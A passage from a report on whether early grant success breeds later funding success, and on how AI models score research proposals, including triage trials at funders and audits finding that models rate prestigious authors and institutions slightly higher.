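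Weighting can balance only what the funder recorded, so the panel may still have chosen applicants who were better in other ways. Stavropoulou and Viney also left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award elsewhere, so that they could compare people who had an award with people who had none. This removed about a tenth of the unsuccessful applicants, probably including many of those who recovered best, and so may exaggerate the gap.

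### A setback that seemed to help

An earlier near-miss study by Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It also found that funding led to more funding. The effect on research output was small. Stavropoulou and Viney cite the study's estimate that a grant of about $1.7 million produced one extra paper in five years.

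In 2019, Wang, Jones and Wang reported a more surprising result, also from NIH data. They followed junior scientists who had applied between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, the standard NIH grant for an independent project. The sample included 561 who had narrowly won a grant and 623 who had narrowly missed one. The two groups had not differed measurably beforehand. The winners' grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

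Over the next ten years, the two groups published about the same number of papers per person, but the losers' papers were more often highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the losers' papers were among the most-cited 5 percent for their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners'. The difference was similar in the next five years. Wang, Jones and Wang concluded that early failure seems to improve the later work of those who persevere.

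The comparison covers only researchers who stayed active in the NIH system, and a near miss made people more likely to leave it. The year after the decision, the share still active was 11 percentage points lower among losers than among winners. If the less able losers gave up, the rest would look better on average even if nobody had learned from failing. To test this, Wang, Jones and Wang removed winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion, and the remaining losers still did better than the remaining winners.

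The narrow losers received about $290,000 less from the NIH than the narrow winners in the first five years, but there was no significant difference in the second five, whereas the Dutch gap kept growing. If losing reduces later funding mainly because people stop applying, we would expect losers who keep applying to catch up. But the losers who kept applying may also have been unusually good.

### Fourteen programmes and six funders

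The Dutch and NIH studies used different data, so their results could differ because of the countries, the funders or the methods. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) therefore tested both results on the same data in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a preprint that *eLife* published with three public reviews. They analysed 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders. Three of the funders are Canadian, and the others are the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), the Luxembourg National Research Fund (FNR) and the Wellcome Trust in Britain.

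Among all early-career applicants, 26 percent of winners later won a grant for more senior researchers, compared with 15 percent of losers. Some difference is expected, and *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that it can be appropriate, because researchers differ in quality and funders want to support the best. To remove these differences in quality, Traag and colleagues compared only the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to each funding line. Among the 1,699 applicants left, 20 percent of winners and 18 percent of losers later won one of the senior grants.

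| Applicants | Winners who later won again | Losers who later won |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch scheme, near the line | 26% | 10% |
| Six funders, everyone | 26% | 15% |
| Six funders, near the line | 20% | 18% |
| Luxembourg (FNR), near the line | 46% | 14% |
| Austria (FWF), near the line | 19% | 15% |
| Canadian health research (CIHR), near the line | 38% | 50% |

Traag and colleagues estimate that winning a grant raises the chance of winning the next by about 3 percentage points for applicants near the funding cutoff. This suggests that most of the 11-point gap among all applicants reflects differences that existed before the award. The evidence for the remaining effect is moderate. Their Bayesian analysis gives a probability of 0.087, reported as a p-value, that the true difference is zero or favours the losers, so the odds are about ten to one that winning helped.

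The Research on Research Institute, which organised the project, overstates the result in its announcement, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, which reports evidence of the effect "across all funders and countries". Narrow losers did better than narrow winners at CIHR, the Canadian health research agency, and among all applicants to the Austrian fund, losers were more likely than winners to win later (23 percent against 16). Most of the differences at single funders were too uncertain to support firm conclusions. Luxembourg is the clear exception, with a gap even larger than the Dutch one. Traag and colleagues suggest that this gap may be partly due to one of Luxembourg's programmes and to a culture of encouraging follow-up applications. CIHR, by contrast, offers bridge grants to highly ranked losers. The size of the effect may therefore depend a good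 deal on how a funder arranges its programmes.

The near-miss comparison is also less reliable here than in the Dutch study, because most of these funders had no strict cutoff. Traag and colleagues had to estimate each cutoff, and panels had some freedom to choose among applicants with similar scores. If a panel's preferences also influenced later decisions, those preferences would look like an effect of the grant. But the two groups looked nearly identical in age, publications and earlier citations, which makes a large error unlikely.

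### Applying again, or scoring higher

Traag and colleagues built a statistical model of all the applications, not only those near the funding line, to separate the two routes. The model estimates each applicant's unobserved quality from their review scores and field-normalised citations, assuming that better applicants tend to get more of both, with a lot of noise. The researchers then tested whether, for applicants of the same estimated quality, an earlier grant changed how soon they applied again and how reviewers scored them.

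Winners applied again sooner. The model treats the wait until the next application as random, so the chance of having applied again within $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-at},$$

where $a$ is the applicant's rate of applying. An earlier grant multiplies this rate by $e^{0.26}$, or about 1.3. For an applicant of average estimated quality, the chance of applying again within five years rises from 29 to 36 percent. This held at every funder they could analyse separately except Health Research BC in Canada, where the effect was close to zero.

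In the main version of the model, reviewers scored earlier winners slightly lower than equally good losers. The difference in application rates is also large enough to explain the whole gap in later success near the funding line. Raising the application rate from 29 to 36 percent is an increase of about a quarter, which would raise an 18 percent chance of later success to about 22 percent. This is only a rough check, because the application and success figures describe somewhat different groups and periods.

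The result for reviewers is less certain than the result for applications because it depends on how closely we assume citations and review scores track quality. If we assume they track it loosely enough, the estimated effect of an earlier grant on later scores becomes positive at several funders. This is presumably because the model then estimates the winners' initial quality less precisely and attributes more of their later high scores to the grant. At CIHR and the Luxembourg fund, the estimate stayed negative across the assumptions tested.

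The application result has a different weakness, which is that Traag and colleagues could follow people only within one funder. A rejected applicant who next applied to another agency, or moved abroad, counts as someone who did not apply again, so the model may overstate how often rejected applicants give up. One of the *eLife* reviewers asked why the researchers did not follow applicants between the six funders, since they had names and affiliations from all of them.

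Another reviewer called the evidence for the Matthew effect "very strong and convincing", which seems generous given the results at individual funders. The same reviewer noted that the model leaves out new fields and changes in funders' strategy. If a funder starts putting money into a growing field, researchers there may apply and win more often, even if the first grant didn't help them win the second. The third reviewer questioned the assumed spread of quality, which allows a few researchers to be extremely far above everyone else, and asked whether the data or the model's starting assumptions produced some of the results.

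Even so, the application route has better support than the review route. It appears in the Dutch data, where the researchers checked whether losers had left academia or the country, and at most of the six funders. The evidence for the review route is mainly that Dutch winners had a higher success rate, but their proposals might have been better.

### Why the losers looked better

Traag and colleagues also found the setback effect near the funding cutoff, but they think it is explained by selection in who applied again. Among people who did, narrow losers' papers from between the two applications had 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for narrow winners' papers. The difference disappeared when the comparison included papers written after the first application by all narrow losers and winners, including those who didn't apply again.

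A simulation shows how rejected applicants can appear to outperform winners even when rejection has no effect on anyone's work. In it, 20 percent of winners apply again regardless of their citations, while only the most-cited 10 percent of losers do. A study that looks only at people who applied again therefore compares ordinary winners with the best losers. Statisticians call this collider bias, because both the grant decision and the quality of a person's work affect who is in the comparison.

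The correction that Wang, Jones and Wang used does not fully solve this problem. If each group has 100 people, and 20 typical winners and the 10 best losers apply again, removing the 10 least-cited winners makes the numbers equal. But the comparison is then between the better half of a typical group and the top tenth of the losers, so the losers will still look better.

Selection explains the replication's results well, but it may not fully explain those from the NIH, which was not among the replication's six funders. Among NIH applicants who stayed in research, winners and losers looked alike before the funding decision. The shares of winners and losers who left also differed by only about 11 percentage points, so selection could explain the results only if staying depended strongly on the quality of researchers' later work. Traag and colleagues could not test this explanation directly because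 they had only averages for each person, not records of individual papers.

The *eLife* reviewers gave other reasons to doubt that rejection generally improves people's work. One pointed out that the setback effect seems to come from only the Austrian funder, one of six. The effect did not appear at any of the six when measured over ten years instead of five. Another reviewer suggested that many early-career awards require a new line of research, which may take time to attract citations. In that case, winners would look worse for a few years because of the grant's requirements.

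### What an unbiased scorer would leave in place

If a funder replaced its reviewers with a scorer that judged every proposal correctly and gave no credit for past awards, people who had stopped applying would still get nothing. In the Dutch study, about 36 percent of the Vidi applicants from the two groups near the funding line won a grant, assuming the groups were the same size. If applicants from both groups had succeeded at that rate, 21.5 percent of the narrow winners and 14.5 percent of the narrow losers would have won a Vidi, because the winners applied more often. The gap would have been 7 percentage points instead of 16.

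With a fair AI scorer, more of the gap would remain if the winners had used their grants to write better proposals, because those proposals should score higher. By the replication's main estimates, nearly all of the gap would remain, because reviewers were giving previous winners no bonus. To narrow it, the funder would have to persuade promising applicants who lost to apply again.

*Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates research communities of 500 members, with language models playing the scientists. Every applicant near the funding line applied again, and narrow winners received no detectable extra funding over the next three simulated years. This is consistent with the effect depending on losers dropping out, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −14.5 to 11.5 units of funding.

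A fair scorer could still make a real difference overall. A near-miss comparison measures only what happens after a grant, and status may already have helped decide who scored near the funding line. Suppose the line is at 80 and reviewers add five points for a well-known supervisor. A proposal that deserves 76 gets 81 and wins, while a better one from an unknown laboratory gets the 79 it deserves and loses. These applicants count as near-equals in the comparison because their scores are close, so it doesn't measure the effect of the five added points.

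The replication's model has the same limitation, because it estimates quality from review scores and citations. If reviewers and readers favour the same people throughout their careers, the model counts that favour as quality. Reviewers could therefore be giving a large bonus for status that an applicant had all along, even if winning a grant brings no extra points.

*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) uses data on successful and failed applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder. It reports that applicants with more citations and more success in earlier applications were more likely to get funding, while those with more publications or more earlier applications were less likely to. These are only correlations, and a good record may be fair evidence that someone can carry out a project. If part of the advantage of a good record comes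 from status, an unbiased scorer could change who wins a first grant, and therefore who has the confidence to apply for the next.

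## How do AI models score research, and do funders use the scores?

An AI scorer could help unknown applicants if it judged their proposals without favouring well-known names. This depends on what its developers trained it to do and what the funder gives it to read. Some scorers are general language models that follow written instructions, while others are trained on citations, past reviews or past funding decisions.

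### Rubrics, reviews and citations

A general language model, the kind behind chatbots, needs only a rubric to score a proposal. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) told each model they tested that it was an expert academic reviewer, listed the criteria that UK funders publish for applicants and reviewers, and asked for a score. Nobody had trained these models on grant decisions. How a model interprets a phrase like "excellent quality and importance" depends mostly on its pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents.

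Developers can also train a model to predict reviewers' scores. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, does this for its biomedical grants, as Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. The developers took three language models already trained on biomedical text. They used full proposals from earlier rounds and their peer-review scores to train each model to sort proposals into a bottom, middle or top class. Reviewers had scored proposals from 1 to 8, and for the 2023 round the bottom class was anything below 5.54.

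A citation-trained evaluator learns from how often scientists cited papers. Its developers have far more examples than developers who train on proposal reviews, because citation counts are public, while proposals and their reviews are usually confidential. But proposals don't receive citations, so the model has to learn from published papers and then score proposals for research that hasn't been done yet.

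### How status can influence a score

The application itself is the most obvious source of status signals, such as a CV or the name of a university. Leaving out the CV doesn't remove them all. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) asks UK applicants to explain, in the section on their approach, how their research environment will help the project succeed, so that section alone may show where they work.

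Removing personal details can also mean that a model has to infer an applicant's competence from the text of the proposal. This happened when Sandström and Thelwall removed them from the Swedish fellowship applications but still asked the models to rate each applicant's competence from 0 to 4.

The scores a model learns to predict can also reflect applicants' status. The "la Caixa" models never received applicants' names or institutions, but the reviewers whose scores they learned from had judged the team as well as the project. If those reviewers scored famous laboratories higher for their fame, and those laboratories' proposals tended to mention the same expensive techniques, a model could learn to reward mentions of those techniques. Before the trial, the foundation checked its past reviews and found no systematic bias. It gives gender and geography as examples of what it looked for, so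 it is unclear whether the check covered reputation.

The third route is pretraining. A general model has processed a great deal of text about which scientists, universities and topics people admire. Specialised models can absorb something similar. Two of the three "la Caixa" models are versions of BioLinkBERT, whose developers pretrained it on medical abstracts and the citation links between them. Citations may therefore have influenced even a model trained to predict review scores. A prestige audit can show whether a model responds to names, but it wouldn't detect a bias towards the subjects and vocabulary of well-known laboratories.

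### Asking ten times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can give the same proposal a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Thelwall and colleagues therefore asked for several scores and averaged them. They combined two sets of instructions, one short and one long, with five slightly different wordings of the request, which gave ten scores per proposal. If a model answers 4 four times and 5 once, the average of 4.2 suggests that the proposal is slightly better than one that scores 4 every time.

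To see what averaging can and can't do, we can split the score that proposal $i$ gets on run $j$ into three parts:

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the proposal's quality, $b_i$ is any error the model repeats in every run for that proposal, and $e_{ij}$ is the random variation between runs. If the random parts are independent, averaging $k$ runs divides their typical size by $\sqrt{k}$, so ten runs remove about two-thirds of it. Averaging does not reduce $b_i$, so if a model favours a famous university, the average will keep that bias and only make it look more precise. In practice, the best model's rank correlation with reviewers rose only from 0.24 with five runs to 0.26 with ten.

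The averaged scores are still poor as absolute marks, because the models scored high and gave nearly everything a similar score. In one EPSRC call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while the best model's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Thelwall and colleagues therefore compared only the rankings.

### Accuracy on real proposals

Their September 2026 study covered 2,267 applications to four open calls in 2023, two run by EPSRC and two by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). Both councils belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. UKRI required the researchers to work in a secure environment with no internet access, which ruled out commercial chatbots. They used six small and medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has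 27 billion parameters. The table gives its rank correlations with the experts.

| Experts | Gemma and the experts' average | Gemma and one expert | One expert and another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Funding panellists | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model did somewhat worse than a single human reviewer, because the fair comparison is 0.19 with 0.24. The 0.26 is higher because it is a correlation with the average of several reviewers, which contains less random error than one reviewer's score and is therefore easier to correlate with. If a funder chose between two proposals by picking the one Gemma ranked higher, it would agree with the reviewers' average 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

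The gap is much wider for panellists, and in one ESRC call the model's average correlation with individual panellists was only 0.08. This is probably partly because the panellists, unlike the model, had seen the initial reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own. This would make panellists agree more with one another, whether or not it made them more accurate. The model also read only the sections on vision and approach, while the experts could consider the team, the budget and the ethics too.

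The Swedish study, from March 2026, found something similar with 142 medical proposals from 1994. Sandström and Thelwall translated the Swedish texts into English and told the models several times that the year was 1994, so that they wouldn't mark ideas down as out of date. The average rank correlation between the models' scores and the experts' was 0.22. Gemma 3 27B again did best, at 0.33, a little over half the correlation between the experts themselves.

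That best result came from titles and summaries alone. When Gemma processed the full proposals, its correlation fell to 0.24. With so few proposals the drop could be chance, but there was no sign that the extra detail helped. It is therefore doubtful that the model assessed the methods in any depth. Models also get positive correlations for journal articles from abstracts that don't contain enough information to judge the work. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that the models may be recognising topics and methods that experts in a field tend to value.

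The models' scores in the Swedish study also agreed more with one another than with the experts' scores, with an average correlation of 0.34. Two models may have the same biases, so a second model's score is not equivalent to an independent second review.

All of these models were small enough for a funder to run on its own equipment, but larger or newer ones may do better. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier research in which medium-sized models scored academic work almost as well as larger commercial ones, though such comparisons go out of date quickly. Size helped up to a point in Thelwall's study, where the smallest Gemma model did much worse than the largest. Two models designed to reason at length before answering also did worse than Gemma, but they had only five runs each. Thelwall and colleagues also cite a study of applications to a physics facility in which the correlations ranged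 from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool.

These figures measure only whether a model agrees with reviewers, not whether it can recognise good research. If both favour well-known universities, the correlation between their scores goes up. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues mention a concern in the research literature that a high correlation could mean an algorithm is copying old biases.

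### How well do humans agree?

Human reviewers' scores are themselves not very reliable. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across the funders, below the 0.75 that researchers usually call good. These values are not directly comparable with the rank correlations in the UK study. Earlier studies had found values between 0.17 and 0.37 for single reviewers. At that level, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

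The UK reviewers' disagreement also limits how closely any model could have matched their scores. If a score is true quality plus random error, as in the earlier model of reviewing, even a perfect judge of quality would not correlate perfectly with a single reviewer. Two reviewers correlate at 0.24, so the perfect judge's correlation would be $\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 0.49. By this rough calculation, Gemma's correlation of 0.19 is about two-fifths of the maximum, and another reviewer's 0.24 is about half.

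In the Norwegian data, the stable tendencies of individual reviewers, such as harshness, accounted for only 3.1 percent of the disagreement. Far more of it depended on the particular application or had no identifiable source. Replacing reviewers with one consistent model would therefore make scores more repeatable mainly by settling uncertain cases the same way every time, rather than by sparing applicants a harsh reviewer. If the model leaned towards established scientists in those cases, there would be no reviewers with different views to offset it.

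Some funders limit AI to triage, which means finding weak proposals early so that experts don't have to review them. The argument is that weak proposals should be easier to identify. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was fundable for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. Chance could explain much of this difference, though. If two reviewers each called a random fifth of the proposals fundable, the second would agree with 80 percent of the first one's rejections and only 20 percent of the approvals.

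### Triage at "la Caixa"

The "la Caixa" Foundation has used AI triage in real funding rounds since 2023. Its health programme gets 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about one in every 15 to 20. The system flags a proposal only if all three of its models independently put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then look at it, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to full peer review like the rest.

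The foundation first tested the system secretly in its 2022 round, when every eligible proposal also went through ordinary review. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives figures for another round.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by AI | Put back by people | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (test only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| Another round | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

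In the test, one of the 86 proposals that the system would have removed won a grant. It was unlike the projects that normally succeed in the programme, and the ordinary reviewers had been divided over it because its impact seemed too local. The foundation had also mixed in 13 proposals that no model had flagged. The two human evaluators who saw one of these agreed to discard it, but it won funding too.

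Only one of the 86 proposals the system removed was a winner, whereas removing 86 at random would have lost about five. But a single case gives only a rough idea of the error rate, and the foundation can't keep checking it in the same way, because proposals that the system removes for real don't get the full review that would show whether they would have won.

In the two rounds after the test, people put back more than a third of the flagged proposals. Few of these seem to have been strong proposals that the models had missed. None of the 30 put back in the test reached the interview stage, and one of the 35 put back in 2023 did but didn't win. The human check is still the main protection for unusual ideas, since the models score a proposal by its similarity to earlier ones. The evaluators worried that they would be less neutral if they knew an algorithm had already rejected a proposal. The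 foundation told them to put a proposal back whenever they were in doubt, because an unnecessary review does much less harm than losing a good project.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who work for the foundation and its contractors, acknowledge that rejected applicants could not appeal, which they regard as a serious weakness. The system also reduced reviewers' workload only modestly, sparing them about 13 percent of the proposals in 2023.

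A bias in this kind of system could keep out people whose work doesn't resemble what the programme has rewarded before. It couldn't give a famous applicant a grant, because the models don't choose winners. The effect would therefore differ from the bonus that Huber's reviewers gave a Nobel laureate, and would be closer to the second half of Merton's verse, in which those with little lose even that.

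### Half the proposals in one call

CRANE (2026), a British cybersecurity research network with funding from EPSRC, tried triage on a larger share of its applicants. In June 2026, it invited proposals for pilot projects worth up to £50,000 each, from a total of about £580,000. It told applicants that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, but promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking.

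The AI tool then rejected half of the proposals before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), so those proposals never reached the promised human panel. Academics objected, and within two weeks CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

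Rejecting half of the proposals is much riskier than rejecting only the few with the lowest scores. Suppose CRANE's tool was about as accurate as Gemma, with a correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Rejecting the bottom half would then remove nearly a third of the proposals that reviewers would have ranked in the top tenth. Rejecting the bottom fifth, about the share that "la Caixa" flags, would remove about 9 percent of those top proposals, even without a human check. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than Gemma, but it would have to be far more accurate for rejecting half to be safe.

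CRANE also required applicants to describe their track record in the proposal. Its call doesn't specify which parts the AI would process, so applicants couldn't tell whether their past success would count at this stage.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI-only decisions might be acceptable for small grants, where expert review costs too much relative to the award. CRANE's grants arguably fit that description, but judging by the backlash, many academics disagree. CRANE also encouraged early-career researchers to apply, and for them even a small grant for a pilot project may be the early gain that makes a larger application possible.

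### What other funders allow

Funders are considering AI mainly because they have too many applications. The Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80 percent in seven years while the number of grants halved. Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) attributes the pressure partly to AI, which makes applications easier to write, and partly to tighter budgets.

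In September 2026, UKRI announced eight measures aimed at cutting its processing times by at least half by 2031. Most don't involve AI scoring. They include limits on the number of applications, interviews for riskier awards, and more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. UKRI will also test triage by its own staff. For AI-assisted assessment, it plans to begin with a retrospective trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the original decisions.

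A retrospective trial is a safe way to start, because no applicant can lose a grant through it. But it measures accuracy against past decisions, so a model that reproduced any favouritism in them would look more accurate than one that didn't. UKRI's announcement includes no results. The closest evidence is Thelwall's study, which seems to be part of a project that UKRI had already funded with about £200,000. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes plans to test AI for triage, as a third reviewer, to summarise other reviews, and as a set of specialist scorers for criteria such as originality.

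The European Research Council (ERC) does not allow its reviewers to score proposals with AI. Its guidance, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (March 2026), prohibits them from asking an AI system to assess a proposal, summarise it as a substitute for reading it, write a first draft of the review or check whether the review has missed anything important. They may use AI to polish their language or look up information on the proposal's topic.

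Besides protecting confidentiality, the ERC's rules forbid reviewers to delegate their judgement, even to a model that runs on their own computer and shares no data. The secure environment that UKRI provided for Thelwall's study would therefore not satisfy the ERC. The rules apply to individual reviewers and panel members, who must make the judgement themselves however accurate or fair a model might be.

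By 2023, according to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, the American NIH and the Australian Research Council had also barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews. Agencies in China, Russia, Canada and Norway used automated systems to help match proposals with suitable reviewers, who did the scoring themselves.

AI scoring may also affect funding without a funder's involvement. Some British universities already use generative AI to assess the quality of their own research for the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps determine how much public research money each university gets. The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* describes this practice, along with widespread scepticism about it among academics and calls for national oversight.

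## Do AI scorers favour well-known authors and institutions?

A prestige audit tests directly whether an AI scorer favours famous applicants, which its agreement with human reviewers doesn't show. Researchers give the scorer the same text several times, changing only the author's name, university or career record, and compare the scores. Any consistent difference must therefore come from those details.

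Several audits have found that language models score a paper higher when it carries a prestigious name or affiliation. The university usually has a small effect, while famous names and long publication records tend to matter more. Other audits found almost no effect, but mostly with models that were poor at judging papers.

### How a prestige audit works

The method comes from research on hiring, in which economists sent employers similar CVs under different names and counted the replies. They couldn't send one employer the same CV twice without revealing the experiment. Experiments on peer reviewers have the same problem, so Huber and colleagues had to invite thousands of researchers to review one manuscript.

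A language model normally keeps no memory between conversations, so researchers can give it the same paper thousands of times. For *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) paid only about $36 for 10,944 scores from three models that were current in October 2026.

Repetition makes the result more precise only up to a point, because a name may have a different effect on different papers. Let $\tau$ be the typical spread of the effect between papers and $\sigma$ the random variation between runs. An audit with $P$ papers and $R$ runs per paper under each name then estimates the average effect with a standard error of

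$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{PR}}.$$

More runs reduce the random variation between responses, but not the variation in the effect from paper to paper, which can be large. Popov changed only the file name of each document and asked for a score from 0 to 10. When the file name gave the author as "Chen" instead of "Sergey", Gemini 4 Argon scored one document 0.24 points higher and another 0.35 points lower. An audit with thousands of responses about ten papers therefore measures the effect precisely for those ten, but much less precisely for papers in general.

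### Ten papers from four universities

For *Prestige over merit* (2025), Howell, Wang and colleagues collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They took ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, each from a different field, and invented 40 authors whose names suggested different genders and ethnic groups. They paired every author with two elite American universities and two less prestigious ones nearby.

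The model answered each of five questions 50 times for every one of the 1,600 combinations of paper, author and university. For two questions, it acted as a journal editor, scoring the paper's quality from 1 to 100 and deciding whether to reject it without review. For the other three, it acted as a specialist reviewer, scoring the quality, writing comments and recommending whether to reject. This produced 400,000 responses, and another 2,500 were for the same papers with no author.

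A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0 percent and the reviewer's by 0.6 percent, both less than one point out of 100. The editor's score fell by 0.5 percent in the physical sciences, 1.1 percent in the biological sciences and 1.7 percent in the social sciences. The average effects of gender and race on quality scores were 0.3 percent or less.

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, emphasised a higher risk of rejection. A less prestigious university affiliation raised the reviewer's rejection rate by 0.5 percentage points, or about one extra rejection in every 200 reviews. The August 2026 revision reports the same figure but describes the effects on rejection as small and mostly fragile. The overall effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it is not clear in any single group of fields.

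The revision also corrects for the number of tests. The analysis by field used 65 tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, 65 independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 96 percent of the time. The editor's lower quality scores remain statistically significant after the correction in all three groups of fields. So does one result about rejection, in which a less prestigious university raised the rejection rate by 1.6 percentage points more for women than for men.

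Papers with no author were rejected most often, at 8.2 percent compared with 6.7 percent overall. This suggests that even an ordinary name and university may help a little. But the figure comes from only 41 rejections in 500 responses, so chance could easily move it by a percentage point.

Even a 1 percent penalty could matter to a funder, because models give most proposals similar scores. In one of the EPSRC calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, 1 percent of Gemma's average score was about a sixth of a standard deviation. Suppose a funder used such scores to choose the top 20 percent of applicants from two groups equal in size and quality. If the scores follow a bell curve and one group has the 1 percent penalty, about 18 percent of that group would be funded, compared with 22 percent of the other.

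The lower scores are a Matthew effect whether or not they are a sensible use of evidence. Howell and colleagues argue that they are a bias, because the text was identical and the university was therefore no evidence of its quality. But a scorer cannot tell that the universities were assigned at random, so giving some weight to the university might reduce its errors, as it might for a human reviewer.

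### What invented CVs reveal about a model

To see what a model associates with each university, Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano from April 2025, write 8,000 fictional CVs for the same authors. The CVs for less prestigious universities listed about 63 percent fewer publications and 74 percent fewer citations. They were also much less likely to give the author tenure, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive American universities. In the CVs, about 31 percent of the women and 55 percent of the men had tenure, a wider gap than the national figures of 41 and 54 percent.

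The CVs are good evidence that training gives a model exaggerated associations between universities and success. They are weaker evidence that these associations caused the lower scores, because different models wrote the CVs and the reviews. The CVs also showed large gaps by gender and race that hardly appeared in the reviews, so a strong association in a model's writing need not have much effect on its scores.

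### Small preferences that break ties

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested more models and more universities. They used 252 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), half of which the conference had accepted. They attributed each paper to authors at eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, and had nine models rate every version from 1 to 10. They compared each paper's ratings between the two groups of universities.

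All nine models favoured the highly ranked group. For six of them, the table shows how often each group got the higher rating for accepted papers. The remaining ratings were ties.

| Model | Stated rating: highly ranked higher | Stated rating: lower-ranked higher | Token-level: highly ranked higher | Token-level: lower-ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 56.8% | 27.7% |
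| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 68.6% | 26.6% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% | 5.5% | 65.3% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | not measured | not measured |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 49.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | not measured | not measured |

The token-level rating uses the probabilities from which a model produces its answer. If a model gives a 60 percent probability to a rating of 6 and 40 percent to a 7, its stated rating is 6, but the average is 6.4. Under a different university the average might fall to 6.3 while the stated rating stays at 6. The token-level rating is this average,

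$$\sum_{r=1}^{10} r\,P(r),$$

so it can detect differences too small to change the stated rating.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret the token-level results as evidence of a hidden bias that later training may have masked but not removed. Rounding could explain much of the contrast with the stated ratings, because whole-number ratings turn small differences into ties. With ties excluded, highly ranked universities got the higher stated rating in 74 percent of Ministral's comparisons and the higher token-level rating in 72 percent. For most of the other models, the token-level results were also no more lopsided than the stated ones. The token-level results also don't show how large the preference was, because a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 1.

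Small differences still matter if a funder ranks proposals by average scores. Averaging many randomly sampled scores, as Thelwall and colleagues did, gives roughly the token-level rating, so a slight preference for prestigious universities could change the order of proposals that would otherwise tie.

To see how many decisions might change, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a cutoff that matched the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7 percent and added an affiliation to papers that had none. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, adding a lower-ranked university moved 17.5 percent of accepted papers below the cutoff, while adding a highly ranked one moved 10.3 percent below it. The effect of prestige is the difference between these figures, about 7 percentage points. Across four models, the differences ranged from 2 to 7 points, both for papers that fell below the cutoff and for papers that rose above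 it.

The author's record made a larger difference than the university. An author with 100 publications at leading venues got a higher rating than one with none in roughly 20 to 50 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, and rarely got a lower one. Senior scientists also tended to get higher ratings than undergraduates for the same paper. These contrasts are extreme, but grant applications usually include the applicant's career stage and publication record.

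Part of the university effect may be a country effect. The lower-ranked group included universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the authors' names matched those countries. One of Gemini's reviews included the comment that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Howell and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing universities that were close together.

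### Famous names and weak CVs

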